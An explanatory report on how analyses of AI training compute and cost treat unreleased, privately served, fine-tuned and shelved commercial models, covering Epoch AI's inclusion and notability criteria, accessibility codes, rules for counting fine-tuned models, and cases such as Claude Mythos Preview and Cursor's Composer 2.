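# How analyses of AI training compute and cost treat unreleased commercial models

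## What compute trends measure and which models they can miss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Analysts count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, where each addition or multiplication is one operation. The counts are so large that people write them in powers of ten. For example, 3e23 FLOP means a 3 followed by 23 zeros.

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the University of Toronto, was trained in 2012 on 1.2 million images, each used 90 times. Processing an image once took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs, or 1.5 billion operations, and calculating the corrections to the network brought the total to three times that. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) multiplies these figures to get about 5e17 FLOP for the whole training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4, the language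 model OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1e25 FLOP, roughly 40 million times as much.

Forecasters follow training compute partly because it is easier to track than other drivers of AI progress. In 2018, OpenAI named three drivers (algorithms, data and compute) and chose to study compute because the other two are hard to track. Compute has also risen along with model performance. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the last decade's performance gains in language models to increases in scale. The EU's AI Act also uses a training-compute threshold.

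Training compute has since become a weaker guide to a model's ability. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese-language report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at 5e26. The model with the most compute therefore need not be the most able, and compute growth rates track only one input to ability.

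### Who publishes the trends

OpenAI's 2018 analysis plotted fifteen systems, from AlexNet to the game-playing program AlphaZero, and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The company chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were documented well enough to estimate that compute. An unreleased commercial model would usually fail at least one of these conditions, and OpenAI acknowledged that other training runs of the same size "may already be happening in a production context".

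Most later work relies on a database that Epoch AI built for the study *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Epoch AI has added to it ever since by reading publications, press releases and news and by running a weekly automated search. It now holds more than 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950. Analysts usually use only a subset, such as the "notable" models (those that pass a test of citations, cost, use, performance or historical importance) or the "frontier" models, which had the most training compute when they were released. The cut-off for the frontier varies even within Epoch AI's documentation, where the overview, *Data on AI Models* (2025), uses the top ten and the guide to the database's fields uses the top five.

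The third regular producer is Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), which publishes a yearly survey of the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its model trends from a February 12, 2026 snapshot of Epoch AI's database and includes a warning that this data is not a census of all AI models. The Index therefore can't independently confirm Epoch AI's trends, because a model missing from the database snapshot is missing from the Index too. The Index also gives a growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 for the world's stock of AI chips. This rate is easy to mistake for a training trend, but the chips serve users as well as train models.

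### From a list of models to a growth rate

To make a trend, an analyst lists models, estimates the compute of each, plots the logarithms of the estimates against date and fits a straight line. Compute grows by multiplication, and taking logarithms turns growth by a constant yearly factor into a straight line. If the line rises by *s* per year in base-10 logarithms, the growth rate is a factor of 10 to the power *s* per year.

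OpenAI's GPT-3 came out on May 28, 2020 and took about 3e23 FLOP to train. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 15, 2023, and its training took an estimated 2e25 FLOP.

- The ratio of the two is 2e25 / 3e23, or about 67.
- The base-10 logarithm of 67 is about 1.82.
- The time between the releases is 1,021 days, or 2.8 years.
- The slope is 1.82 / 2.8, or 0.65 per year.
- The growth rate is 10 to the power 0.65, or about 4.5 times a year.

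At that pace compute doubles every five and a half months.

A trend line drawn through two points is affected by the errors in both. Epoch AI labels its estimates by reliability, and even the best label, "Confident", allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction. The same calculation gives growth of 3.0 times a year if GPT-4 took a third of the estimated compute, and 6.7 times a year if it took three times the estimate.

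Fitting a line to many points reduces the effect of such errors. For one of its published trends, Epoch AI started from a version of the database with over 2,700 models and kept the 428 notable ones since 2010 that had both a date and a compute figure. The fitted line shows compute growing four to five times a year. It accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, and the remaining scatter is large because a notable model can be tiny. The 2023 entries include PeptideBERT, a biology model at 4.9e16 FLOP, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5e25, a billion times larger.

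Compute trends plot each model by the date it was published, announced or released, which can be months after training ended. This report calls that gap the release lag. If the lag were the same for every model, it would shift the whole trend line sideways without changing its slope, but the slope changes if companies have begun to hold models back for longer.

### What counts as training, and what it costs

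Developers train a modern language model in stages. Pretraining comes first, when the model learns from a huge general collection of text. Post-training is everything after that, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

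Post-training can change a model a great deal. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, in an account of Kaplan's article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal ability index.

A base model is a trained model that developers train further to make other models. OpenAI, for instance, made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3. Epoch AI lists GPT-3 at 3.1e23 FLOP and InstructGPT at 3.2e23. It defines a model's training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, so nearly all of InstructGPT's total is compute used to train GPT-3, and adding the two figures would count that compute twice.

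The final training run is the one that produced the finished model, not counting earlier experiments and failed attempts. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending treats a run as final only if it produced the version that OpenAI released, and it excludes preparatory "derisking" runs. Under that definition, a full-size run whose model is never released is not a final run, and its cost is not separated from the rest of the company's compute spending.

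The cost of a training run can mean the purchase price of the whole computer cluster or the much smaller amortized cost, which is the share of that price that the run uses up. If a hypothetical cluster costs $100 million and lasts four years, a three-month run occupies one-sixteenth of its life, so the amortized hardware cost is $6.25 million. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the cost figures in the database are amortized hardware costs plus energy.

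### Grades of availability

"Unreleased" covers several situations, and a model's chance of reaching an analyst's list depends on which one it is in.

| Grade | Who can use the model | Usual public trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloadable | Anyone with suitable hardware | The model's parameters, often a technical report |
| Open interface | Anyone who signs up for the programming interface (API) | Announcement, prices, outside test results |
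| Product only | Users of an app or website | Announcement, whatever users can test by hand |
| Privately served | Customers whom the developer chooses | Customers' statements, press reports, sometimes an announcement |
| Internal-only | The developer's own staff | Sometimes a paper or a chart, often nothing |
| Trained and shelved | Nobody | Leaks or later remarks, often nothing |

Models in the top three rows are publicly released, which gives analysts plenty to work with. Meta's Llama 2-70B, for example, can be downloaded under a restricted license. The open interface has become the most common release route, used for 45 of the 95 notable models from 2025 that Stanford HAI sorted by access.

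The databases do not clearly distinguish the bottom three rows. Epoch AI calls a model "unreleased" if the public cannot access it, and Stanford HAI does so if only its developers or select partners can use it. Under either definition, a model with a hundred paying corporate customers gets the same label as one that was never used outside the laboratory.

Some unreleased models are well documented. Bloomberg never released BloombergGPT, the finance language model it built with Johns Hopkins University, but it and its collaborators published a paper about the model in March 2023, and Epoch AI lists its training compute as 2.4e23 FLOP. Epoch also lists Saudi Aramco's Aramco Metabrain AI at 1e25 FLOP and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2e25 FLOP. Behemoth is marked as a preview because Meta announced it in April 2025 without releasing it alongside the smaller Scout and Maverick models.

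Companies reveal other models in too little detail for a compute trend to include them. Charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November of that year, 机器之心 reported. A similar OpenAI chart includes one such model, from November. The charts show outsiders that these models exist and roughly how good they are, but a compute trend also needs an operation count, which a company would have to disclose separately.

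A model can be missing from a compute trend for several reasons. Epoch AI requires reliable documentation that a model exists, so a model that nobody outside the company hears of never enters its database. A model in the database may fail the notability test, or pass it but have no estimate of training compute. Many models lack this estimate, including released ones. Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's records (38%) have one.

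### What an incomplete list could distort

A list that omits models understates total spending by the amount those models cost. If companies withheld a random tenth of their models every year, the estimated growth rate would be slightly less certain but, on average, the same. The estimate becomes biased when the missing models differ from the listed ones in a way that changes over time, for example if the largest models have become more likely to stay private since 2023.

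Datasets of training compute probably miss models at both ends of the scale. Epoch AI, in its projections of how many models will pass given compute thresholds, notes that models with less compute are less likely to have public documentation or to qualify as notable. The companies with the largest budgets now acknowledge having strong models that nobody outside the company can use. Leaving out small models from recent years makes the fitted line too steep, while leaving out large ones makes it too flat.

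## Deciding whether a privately served model belongs in the sample

A model can affect a trend line only if it is documented, is notable and has a compute estimate. Some analysts also require public release. Only the release requirement excludes privately served models by definition, though the other three exclude many models whether or not the public can use them.

### Epoch AI's criteria

Most published trends use Epoch AI's database, so its criteria settle most cases. In the version of June 2026, Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets three conditions for an entry:

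- reliable documentation shows that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning;
- the model has a component that learns;
- somebody actually trained it, so a purely theoretical design does not count.

Epoch AI's inclusion criteria do not require public release, and the documentation need not come from the developer. For example, Epoch AI accepts the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, which has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed. For newer models without a technical paper, the database's source field can hold an announcement or a news article, according to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the fields. A private model can therefore be included if a reliable news report describes it.

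The next test marks some entries as notable. Epoch AI's *Downloads* offers the notable models as a separate file and recommends that file for data analysis, so a model that fails the test drops out of most trends. To pass, a model has to meet any one of these criteria:

- over 5,000 citations;
- a training compute cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater;
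- over one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, typically on a recognized benchmark;
- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- notability at least as great as any of the above, in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff.

Release is missing here too.

The minimum cost for inclusion rises with the record, because one percent of the record exceeds $1 million once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million. If the record were $500 million, a model would need to cost $5 million to qualify on cost. A $2 million model would have qualified while the record was below $200 million but would fail now, unless it met another criterion. The rule therefore excludes more small models from recent years than from earlier ones, which by itself slightly raises the slope of the fitted line.

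Epoch AI's pages also give different criteria for notability. The database's front page, *AI models*, sets the citation threshold at 1,000 and the cost threshold at a flat $1 million. A paper with 3,000 citations meets that citation threshold but not the one on the other page. Anyone comparing counts of notable models across years should record which version of the criteria each count is based on.

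A private model can't easily meet every criterion for inclusion. It needs a published paper and some years to accumulate citations. Most models shared by a few hundred organizations won't reach a million monthly users, and historical significance can only be judged in hindsight. That leaves cost, performance and staff discretion. Cost is hard to apply because someone has to estimate it first, and Epoch AI has a cost figure for only 225 of its 3,731 models (6%).

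A privately served model has the best chance of entering the sample through its performance. Epoch AI asks for good reason to believe that the model was the best in existence at some task of genuine interest. The default evidence is a score on a recognized benchmark, meaning one with 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a place in a reputable peer-reviewed publication. Staff can also accept a strong user preference study or a convincing demonstration. A private model can qualify on published scores from its developer's own tests, but an equally strong model is left out if its developer publishes nothing.

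### Accessibility codes

Epoch AI records who can use each model, but this field plays no part in the criteria. Three codes cover models whose parameters the public can download: "Open weights (unrestricted)", "Open weights (restricted use)" and "Open weights (non-commercial)". "API access" means that the public cannot download the model but can reach it through a programming interface, and possibly through a hosted service as well. "Hosted access (no API)" means that the public can reach the model only through a hosted service. Models that the public cannot reach at all are coded "Unreleased".

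"Unreleased" is the correct code even for models with paying private customers. These customers usually connect through an API, but the "API access" code doesn't apply because the field describes access by the public.

It is easy to filter on the wrong field because the database has two accessibility columns, one for the model and one for its training code, and both use the word "Unreleased". Meta's downloadable Llama 2-70B is listed as "Open weights (restricted use)" in the model column and "Unreleased" in the code column. An analyst who excludes unreleased models using the code column would drop Llama 2-70B, one of the best-documented models in the database.

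Some codes are also out of date or missing. The table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists models with their accessibility codes and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number for general ability. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, o3-pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 are all coded "Unknown", although the public could use all four. Two of the three highest scores belong to models with this code, so an analyst who kept only entries with an explicit release code would lose both. In the database as a whole, 850 of 3,731 models have no accessibility code. An analyst who includes only released models therefore has to look up the blank and "Unknown" entries by hand.

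The same table contains many models that really were unreleased, including DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, Google's GLaM and PaLM, Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing model, and the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, whose other versions Meta did release. Seven models in the table are dated between December 2021 and April 2022 and score above 100 on the index. Five of the seven are labeled "Unreleased", so a rule that admitted only released models would leave just InstructGPT and GPT-3.5, both from OpenAI.

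### How many models each filter removes

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts models that probably took more than 1e23 FLOP to train.

| Stage | Models left | Removed at this stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known and likely above 1e23 FLOP | At least 324 | |
| Also notable | 156 | 168 |
| Also with a specific compute estimate | 84 | 72 |

After filtering, analysts can plot about a quarter of the 324 known models in this range. The notability test removes more models than any other filter, and most of those it removes are well below the frontier. The 324 don't include models unknown outside their company, and no one can say how many of those there are.

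Compute figures are missing for models of every size. Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models for 2023, including only models with a new training run of their own, a choice the next section discusses. Training compute was known for 44 of them. The other 26 (37%) could not be included in a compute trend.

The researchers judged that adding these models would make little difference to their forecasts. Since 2010, the number of notable base models has grown 12% a year, and the number with compute figures has grown 18% a year. Extending these trends gives 88 notable models in 2025, 61 of them with compute figures, and 155 in 2030, 140 of them with compute figures. The gap nearly closes only because the method assumes that both growth rates will continue, which would raise the share of notable models with a compute figure from 63% in 2023 to 90% in 2030. However, the researchers also note that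 the number of notable models with known compute has fallen since 2021, and that frontier developers have tended to publish fewer training details. Epoch AI attributes much of the decline to slow reporting, since small models may need years to collect citations. That could well be right for small models, but it does not explain missing figures for famous ones.

The study also assumes that the largest models of any period will probably be publicly known, while smaller ones may not be. The cases from 2026 mostly fit that assumption with respect to the models' existence, but much less well with respect to their compute.

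### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented privately served model is Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic. It was held back from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The dates are:

- February 24, 2026: Anthropic gave its own staff an early version, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document it published on the model's abilities and risks.
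- March: a data leak exposed the model, and Fortune was the first to report that it existed.
- April 7: Anthropic announced it, with access for launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase and for over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. By its account, many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.
- June 2: Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first, as it set out in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).
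- June 9: Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It was the first public model of the same class, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

The public waited 63 days from the announcement, and 105 days from the first internal use, for a model of this class. Mythos Preview itself never became public. Anthropic said in April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it did not plan to make the model generally available.

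Claude Mythos Preview was still clearly a commercial product. Anthropic covered participants' initial use with up to $100 million in credits and set a price for later use of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). Customers could reach the model through Anthropic's own interface and three cloud platforms. For one of these platforms, Microsoft Azure, *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* states that usage is charged to the subscriber's credit card. Under Epoch AI's definitions, the model is nevertheless "Unreleased".

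Mythos Preview easily passes the first filter, based on the press report by March and Anthropic's own report by April. It should also pass the notability test, since Anthropic reported the highest scores of any model yet on a variety of software coding tasks.

The compute filter is then hard to apply to the model. Its system card describes the training data and mentions substantial post-training, but gives no operation count. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt speculated that training took around 1e27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's total computing power. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes this guess and notes that the long-run trend would also predict about 1e27. Its author found no reliable estimates for recent models.

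The guess's agreement with the trend is weak support for it. A guess that falls on the trend line adds nothing to an estimate of the trend, and using it would be circular if the guesser had the trend in mind. Anthropic has since disclosed that most Claude models it released in 2026 took under 1e26 FLOP, which leaves open whether Mythos Preview was an exception. Epoch AI's loosest label, "Speculative", allows an error of a factor of 30 in either direction. For an estimate of about 1e27 FLOP, the range is 3.3e25 to 3e28, which includes both a run about the size of Grok 4's and one sixty times larger.

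Analysts now lack compute figures for the strongest commercial models, whether or not those models are publicly released. Mythos 5 came out in June for partners and Fable 5 for everybody, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

Later models in the series create a different risk, which is counting one training run twice. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with safeguards on the public version that block or limit its performance in risky areas. An analyst who includes only released models will count the training run once, as Fable 5.2, but one who also includes private models could count it again as Mythos 5.2. Epoch AI prefers the version with the most compute in a family of related models,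 but that rule doesn't favor either one here, so it is safest to list the training run once under both names.

Access can also be withdrawn. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. If the release condition is that the public can use a model today, the sample changes whenever public access is suspended or restored. The condition should be that the public has been able to use the model at some point.

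### Government, custom and shelved models

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers who work in classified settings. The announcement is enough to pass the documentation filter. Notability is harder to establish, because outsiders cannot test the models and the customers cannot talk freely about them. The models fail the compute filter, and outsiders also cannot tell how much new training went into them. If Anthropic adapted an existing Claude model, the new compute could be a tiny part of the total, and leaving out the government version would barely affect a growth trend.

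Custom models for a single company usually involve a lot of specialist work and very little compute by frontier standards. In 2024 OpenAI described a case-law model it had trained for Harvey, a legal software company, using the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of additional text. Meta trained Llama 2-70B on 2 trillion tokens, 200 times as many. Many such contracts must exist that neither party has announced, and the resulting models are left out of the sample. As long as these models are this small, omitting them can't affect a trend in the largest training runs, though it would affect a count of models.

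Bloomberg, by contrast, trained its custom model, BloombergGPT, from scratch. A release requirement would exclude it, even though it is better documented than nearly every model the public uses in 2026.

Shelved models are the hardest to treat consistently. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Because its existence is public, it could enter a database, and staff might judge it notable for its cost. But news reports about a shelved model tend to give its name and the reason it was shelved, not the number of operations used to train it. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI trained it from scratch. If it shares a base model with a released version, most of its compute is already in the sample.

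Analyses can give a compute figure for an unreleased model when its developer talks about it, so they can include Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth on a compute chart. They can only guess where to place Mythos Preview, even though about 200 organizations could use it.

### Three rules for inclusion

An analyst who has got this far can choose among three inclusion rules. They differ in the question that the resulting trend answers.

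| Rule | Question it answers | Private or shelved models it admits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publicly released | How much compute is behind the models that anyone can use? | None, except through a public twin such as Fable 5.2 |
| Served to any customer | How much compute is behind the models that developers supply to others? | Mythos Preview, Claude Gov, Harvey's model |
| Trained at all | How much compute do developers put into models? | All of the above, plus BloombergGPT, Behemoth and GPT-6.1 Astra |

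Samples used to estimate growth rates should include every trained model, released or not. A growth rate is supposed to measure how fast developers are scaling up training, and the decision to release a model comes after training. That decision can also depend on how capable the model is. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, for example, because of its large increase in capabilities. Counting only released models can therefore exclude a model because it is strong. To the extent that strong models tend to be large, this removes some of the largest models from the sample in the years when companies become cautious.

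The release rule also undermines comparisons with earlier years. It would exclude AlphaZero, which OpenAI's 2018 analysis included even though DeepMind only described it in papers and never released it. It would also exclude Gopher, GLaM, Chinchilla and PaLM. Applying the rule only to recent models would compare everything laboratories trained in 2022 with only the models they chose to sell in 2026.

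A reasonable objection to including every model trained is that nobody can do it. Analysts see only the models that somebody documents, and what they know about the private ones is often a guess. Including Mythos Preview at 1e27 FLOP could distort the results more than leaving it out. A sample of released models at least has a clear boundary that other researchers can check.

The practical difficulty is mostly a reason to decide separately whether a model belongs in the population and whether its compute figure is good enough to use. The 26 notable base models of 2023 without a figure belong in the population too, and nobody proposes to exclude them. The sensible course is to list Mythos Preview, mark its compute as unknown or speculative, and fit the line both with and without it. The guess matters only if the two lines differ, in which case readers would want to know that the growth rate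 depends on one model. The later section on the growth rate shows how far a missing or late model can move the line.

The same rule applies even more clearly to spending totals. A company pays for its chips and electricity whether or not it releases the model, so a total that leaves out shelved models is too low. The total should count each training run once, so that the cost shared by Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 isn't counted twice. A custom model such as Harvey's adds so little compute that an analyst can ignore it, but custom models together may add enough to matter.

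In capability forecasts, by contrast, the answer depends on who is supposed to have the capability. For example, Anthropic's staff had AI that could find serious software flaws on its own at the level of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. Selected companies had it several weeks before the April 7 announcement. The public had it on June 9 at the earliest, when Fable 5 came out with safeguards that might have blocked some of that work. All three dates are correct, but a forecast about what ordinary criminals or small firms can do should use the public date, while a forecast about whether the technology is possible should use an earlier one.

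For most capability forecasts, the "served to any customer" rule seems the best compromise. It includes models soon after they exist, and outside customers produce evidence beyond the developer's own tests. By June 2026, Anthropic reported, the first partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The count is Anthropic's, but about 50 organizations were in a position to contradict it, while no outside organization could do so for an internal-only model. Epoch AI has in effect followed this rule in its work on capabilities. Its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relies mostly on evidence about Mythos Preview, which was never available to the public.

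The same article reports that, according to skeptics, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. This limits how much the choice to include a private model matters. When a competitor releases a comparable model soon afterward, a forecast based only on public models is late by just the time between the two models. The error grows only if every leading developer holds back its models at once.

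Analysts have less freedom to choose the sample in forecasts about regulation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models will be captured by compute thresholds in government rules, such as the 1e25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. In such a forecast, a private model belongs in the sample if the law covers it.

One list can serve all of these uses if it records, for each training run, the dates of first known internal use, first outside customer access and first public access, along with who supplied the compute figure. A date stays blank if the event has not happened. For Mythos Preview, the entries are February 24, "several weeks before April 7" and a blank. With this list, readers can apply any of the three inclusion rules without collecting the data again.

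## Deciding how to count a model fine-tuned from a released one

Once a private model is in the sample, the analyst needs a compute figure for it. If a company trained the model from scratch, as Bloomberg did with BloombergGPT, the figure covers the whole training run. Many private models have no such run behind them. Their developers took a base model that already has its own entry and trained it further, and an analyst can count the result in three ways:

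- The cumulative rule gives the fine-tuned model the compute of its base plus the compute that the later training added.
- The incremental rule gives it only the added compute.
- The distinct-run rule gives it no entry at all, because its developer did not start a new training run from scratch.

Fine-tuning here means any further training of an existing model, including months of reinforcement learning on a large cluster. Researchers often use the word more narrowly, for a small amount of training on selected examples.

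### Which analyses use which rule

Epoch AI applies the cumulative rule in its database, even when another company trained the base model. A separate column lists the compute of the fine-tuning alone, which the incremental rule needs, but only 260 models have a value there. Another column names the base model for 709 of the database's 3,731 models, so an analyst can look up the added compute for at most 37% of those 709.

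Subtracting the base model's training compute from the fine-tuned model's gives an unreliable estimate of the compute added by fine-tuning when that amount is small. InstructGPT's figure is only 1e22 FLOP above GPT-3's, and because of rounding alone, the actual difference could be anywhere from almost zero to 2e22 FLOP.

The database also treats compute and training time inconsistently. A fine-tuned model's compute includes the compute used to train its base model, but its training time excludes the base model's training time if the base had already been published. Suppose a company spends ten days and 5e23 FLOP fine-tuning a published base model that was trained with 5e25 FLOP. Dividing the recorded compute by the recorded time gives about 5e24 FLOP a day, roughly a hundred times the company's actual rate.

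Epoch AI switches to the distinct-run rule for several of its studies. One splits the growth of training compute into faster chips, more chips and longer runs. For that study, Epoch AI first dropped every model fine-tuned from a base model, explaining that such models are "less reflective of trends in pre-training scaling". It then kept only the models that were among the ten largest at release, and finally removed those from before 2018. Training compute for the remaining 63 models grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year. In a comparison of Chinese developers with the rest of the world, Epoch AI removed models such as Med-PaLM, the medical version of Google's PaLM, "to avoid duplicating training compute data" before picking the ten largest in each group.

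The order matters when an analyst both removes fine-tuned models and picks the top ten by cumulative compute. Suppose ten companies each fine-tune the leading base model, adding slightly to its compute. If the analyst picks the top ten first, the fine-tuned versions fill the list and the base model comes eleventh. Removing the fine-tuned models then leaves an empty sample.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the main study of training costs, also follows the distinct-run rule. It excludes fine-tuned versions of any model that has its own entry, "to avoid double-counting costs". Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of how many models will pass given compute thresholds follows the same rule. It counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because the Chinese company DeepSeek made the reasoning model R1 by post-training V3. The forecasters wanted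 to avoid counting potentially many variants that are hard to track. They concede that some variants could be significant themselves, and that a regulator who counts each deployed variant would get a higher number.

These studies make the same choice for different reasons, and not every reason applies to every use of the data. Double counting inflates a total, but a trend line doesn't sum the models, so including a near-copy only gives one training run extra weight. Tracking pretraining is a good reason to exclude R1, but the trend line then shows only how fast pretraining has grown, which may no longer match the growth of training as a whole.

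The distinct-run rule also makes the data depend on what developers choose to publish. DeepSeek released V3 first, so R1's reinforcement learning has no entry. If DeepSeek had released only R1, the entry for R1 would have included both V3's training and the reinforcement learning. The rule therefore counts all of a company's post-training if the company releases only its finished models, but not if it also releases the base models.

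### Ten small additions and one large one

Suppose a developer releases a base model that took 5e25 FLOP to train. Ten companies then each fine-tune a private version using another 5e23 FLOP, or 1% of the base model's training compute.

The cumulative rule assigns 5.05e25 operations to each private version. The ten versions come to 5.05e26, and adding the base brings the sum to 5.55e26. The chips performed 5e25 operations for the base and 5e24 for all the fine-tuning, or 5.5e25 in total, so the sum is about ten times the true total. The incremental rule gives the right total. The distinct-run rule gives 5e25, which is 9% too low, but the analyst can reach that figure without finding any of the private models, which is an advantage when nobody has announced them.

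Now an eleventh company takes the same base and adds 1.5e26 FLOP of reinforcement learning, again for a private model.

| | Sum with ten small versions | Sum after the eleventh model | Largest single entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute actually used | 5.5e25 | 2.05e26 | |
| Cumulative rule | 5.55e26 | 7.55e26 | 2e26 |
| Incremental rule | 5.5e25 | 2.05e26 | 1.5e26 |
| Distinct-run rule | 5e25 | 5e25 | 5e25 |

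The distinct-run total hasn't changed, although the eleventh company used three times the base model's training compute. The rule now leaves out 76% of the compute. It also puts the largest model at a quarter of its true training compute, an error of roughly one year's growth on a trend that rises about fourfold a year.

The incremental rule still gives the right sum, but its figures for single models are misleading. It lists each of the ten small versions at 5e23 FLOP, just above GPT-3, although each builds on a base model trained with 5e25 FLOP. On a chart of ability against compute, they would look far too capable for the compute listed. Cumulative figures are right for each model, but adding them up counts the base model's compute more than once.

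### How much compute now comes after pretraining

The eleventh company would have been an unusual case a few years ago. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to an essay that Epoch AI published in 2025 with writers from Google DeepMind. At those shares, everything after pretraining adds at most a ninth of the compute that pretraining used, so an analyst who leaves it out underestimates the total only slightly.

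The essay gives two later cases. For o1-high, a version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, the added training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. OpenAI has not published the compute or confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, so both are guesses. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental relative of R1, reinforcement learning used about one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining.

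Neither addition is larger than its base, but the essay also puts growth at roughly tenfold every three to five months for reasoning training and four to five times a year for pretraining. If both rates held, an addition worth 10% of the base would equal the base within about four to seven months. Growth that fast can't last long, because post-training would soon need all the company's chips. The figures are good evidence that post-training was about to catch up with pretraining, but poor evidence of its share since then.

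The essay also argues against adding the two kinds of compute into one number, because an operation of reasoning training adds more ability than an operation of further pretraining. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. The essay estimates that using the same small amount of compute for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. If that advantage persists as post-training grows, a developer could train a model that stays well under a compute threshold but is far more able than the models the threshold was meant to catch.

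The o1 comparison is weaker than it looks because some of the gain comes from o1 spending more computation on each answer. R1-Zero is clearer evidence because the same model was tested before and after reinforcement learning. Neither result shows how many pretraining operations one reinforcement-learning operation is worth, and the essay concedes that nobody understands the contributions well enough to say. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that its own estimates add pretraining and post-training compute without weighting them.

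The argument applies when compute is used as a sign of a model's ability. For an analyst who wants to know how many operations a company's chips performed, the plain sum is correct. For estimating ability, it helps to report pretraining and post-training compute separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. A student usually has its own training run, so it gets an entry even under the distinct-run rule, but that entry leaves out the teacher's compute. If the teacher is a private model, its compute may not be counted at all. For example, Meta trained the two released Llama 4 models by distillation from the unreleased Behemoth, so an analyst who counts only released models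 would list the two students and omit the 5.2e25 FLOP used to train Behemoth.

### Cursor's Composer 2

A commercial model has since come close to the numbers in the worked example. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched Composer 2 as its own model without mentioning a base model. Users soon spotted references to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed that it had started from that model.

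Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest came from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) and VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead describes the figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", which would exclude reinforcement learning. Robinson's post, quoted in techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026), refers to "the compute spent on the final model", so the quarter is a share of the total compute.

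The figure may not be reliable. It is a round number from one executive, who gave it while answering criticism that Cursor had passed off someone else's model as its own, so he had a motive to give the base model a small share. Moonshot did not have that motive. Its statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), credited Cursor with "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training", which is consistent with a large addition but does not give a number.

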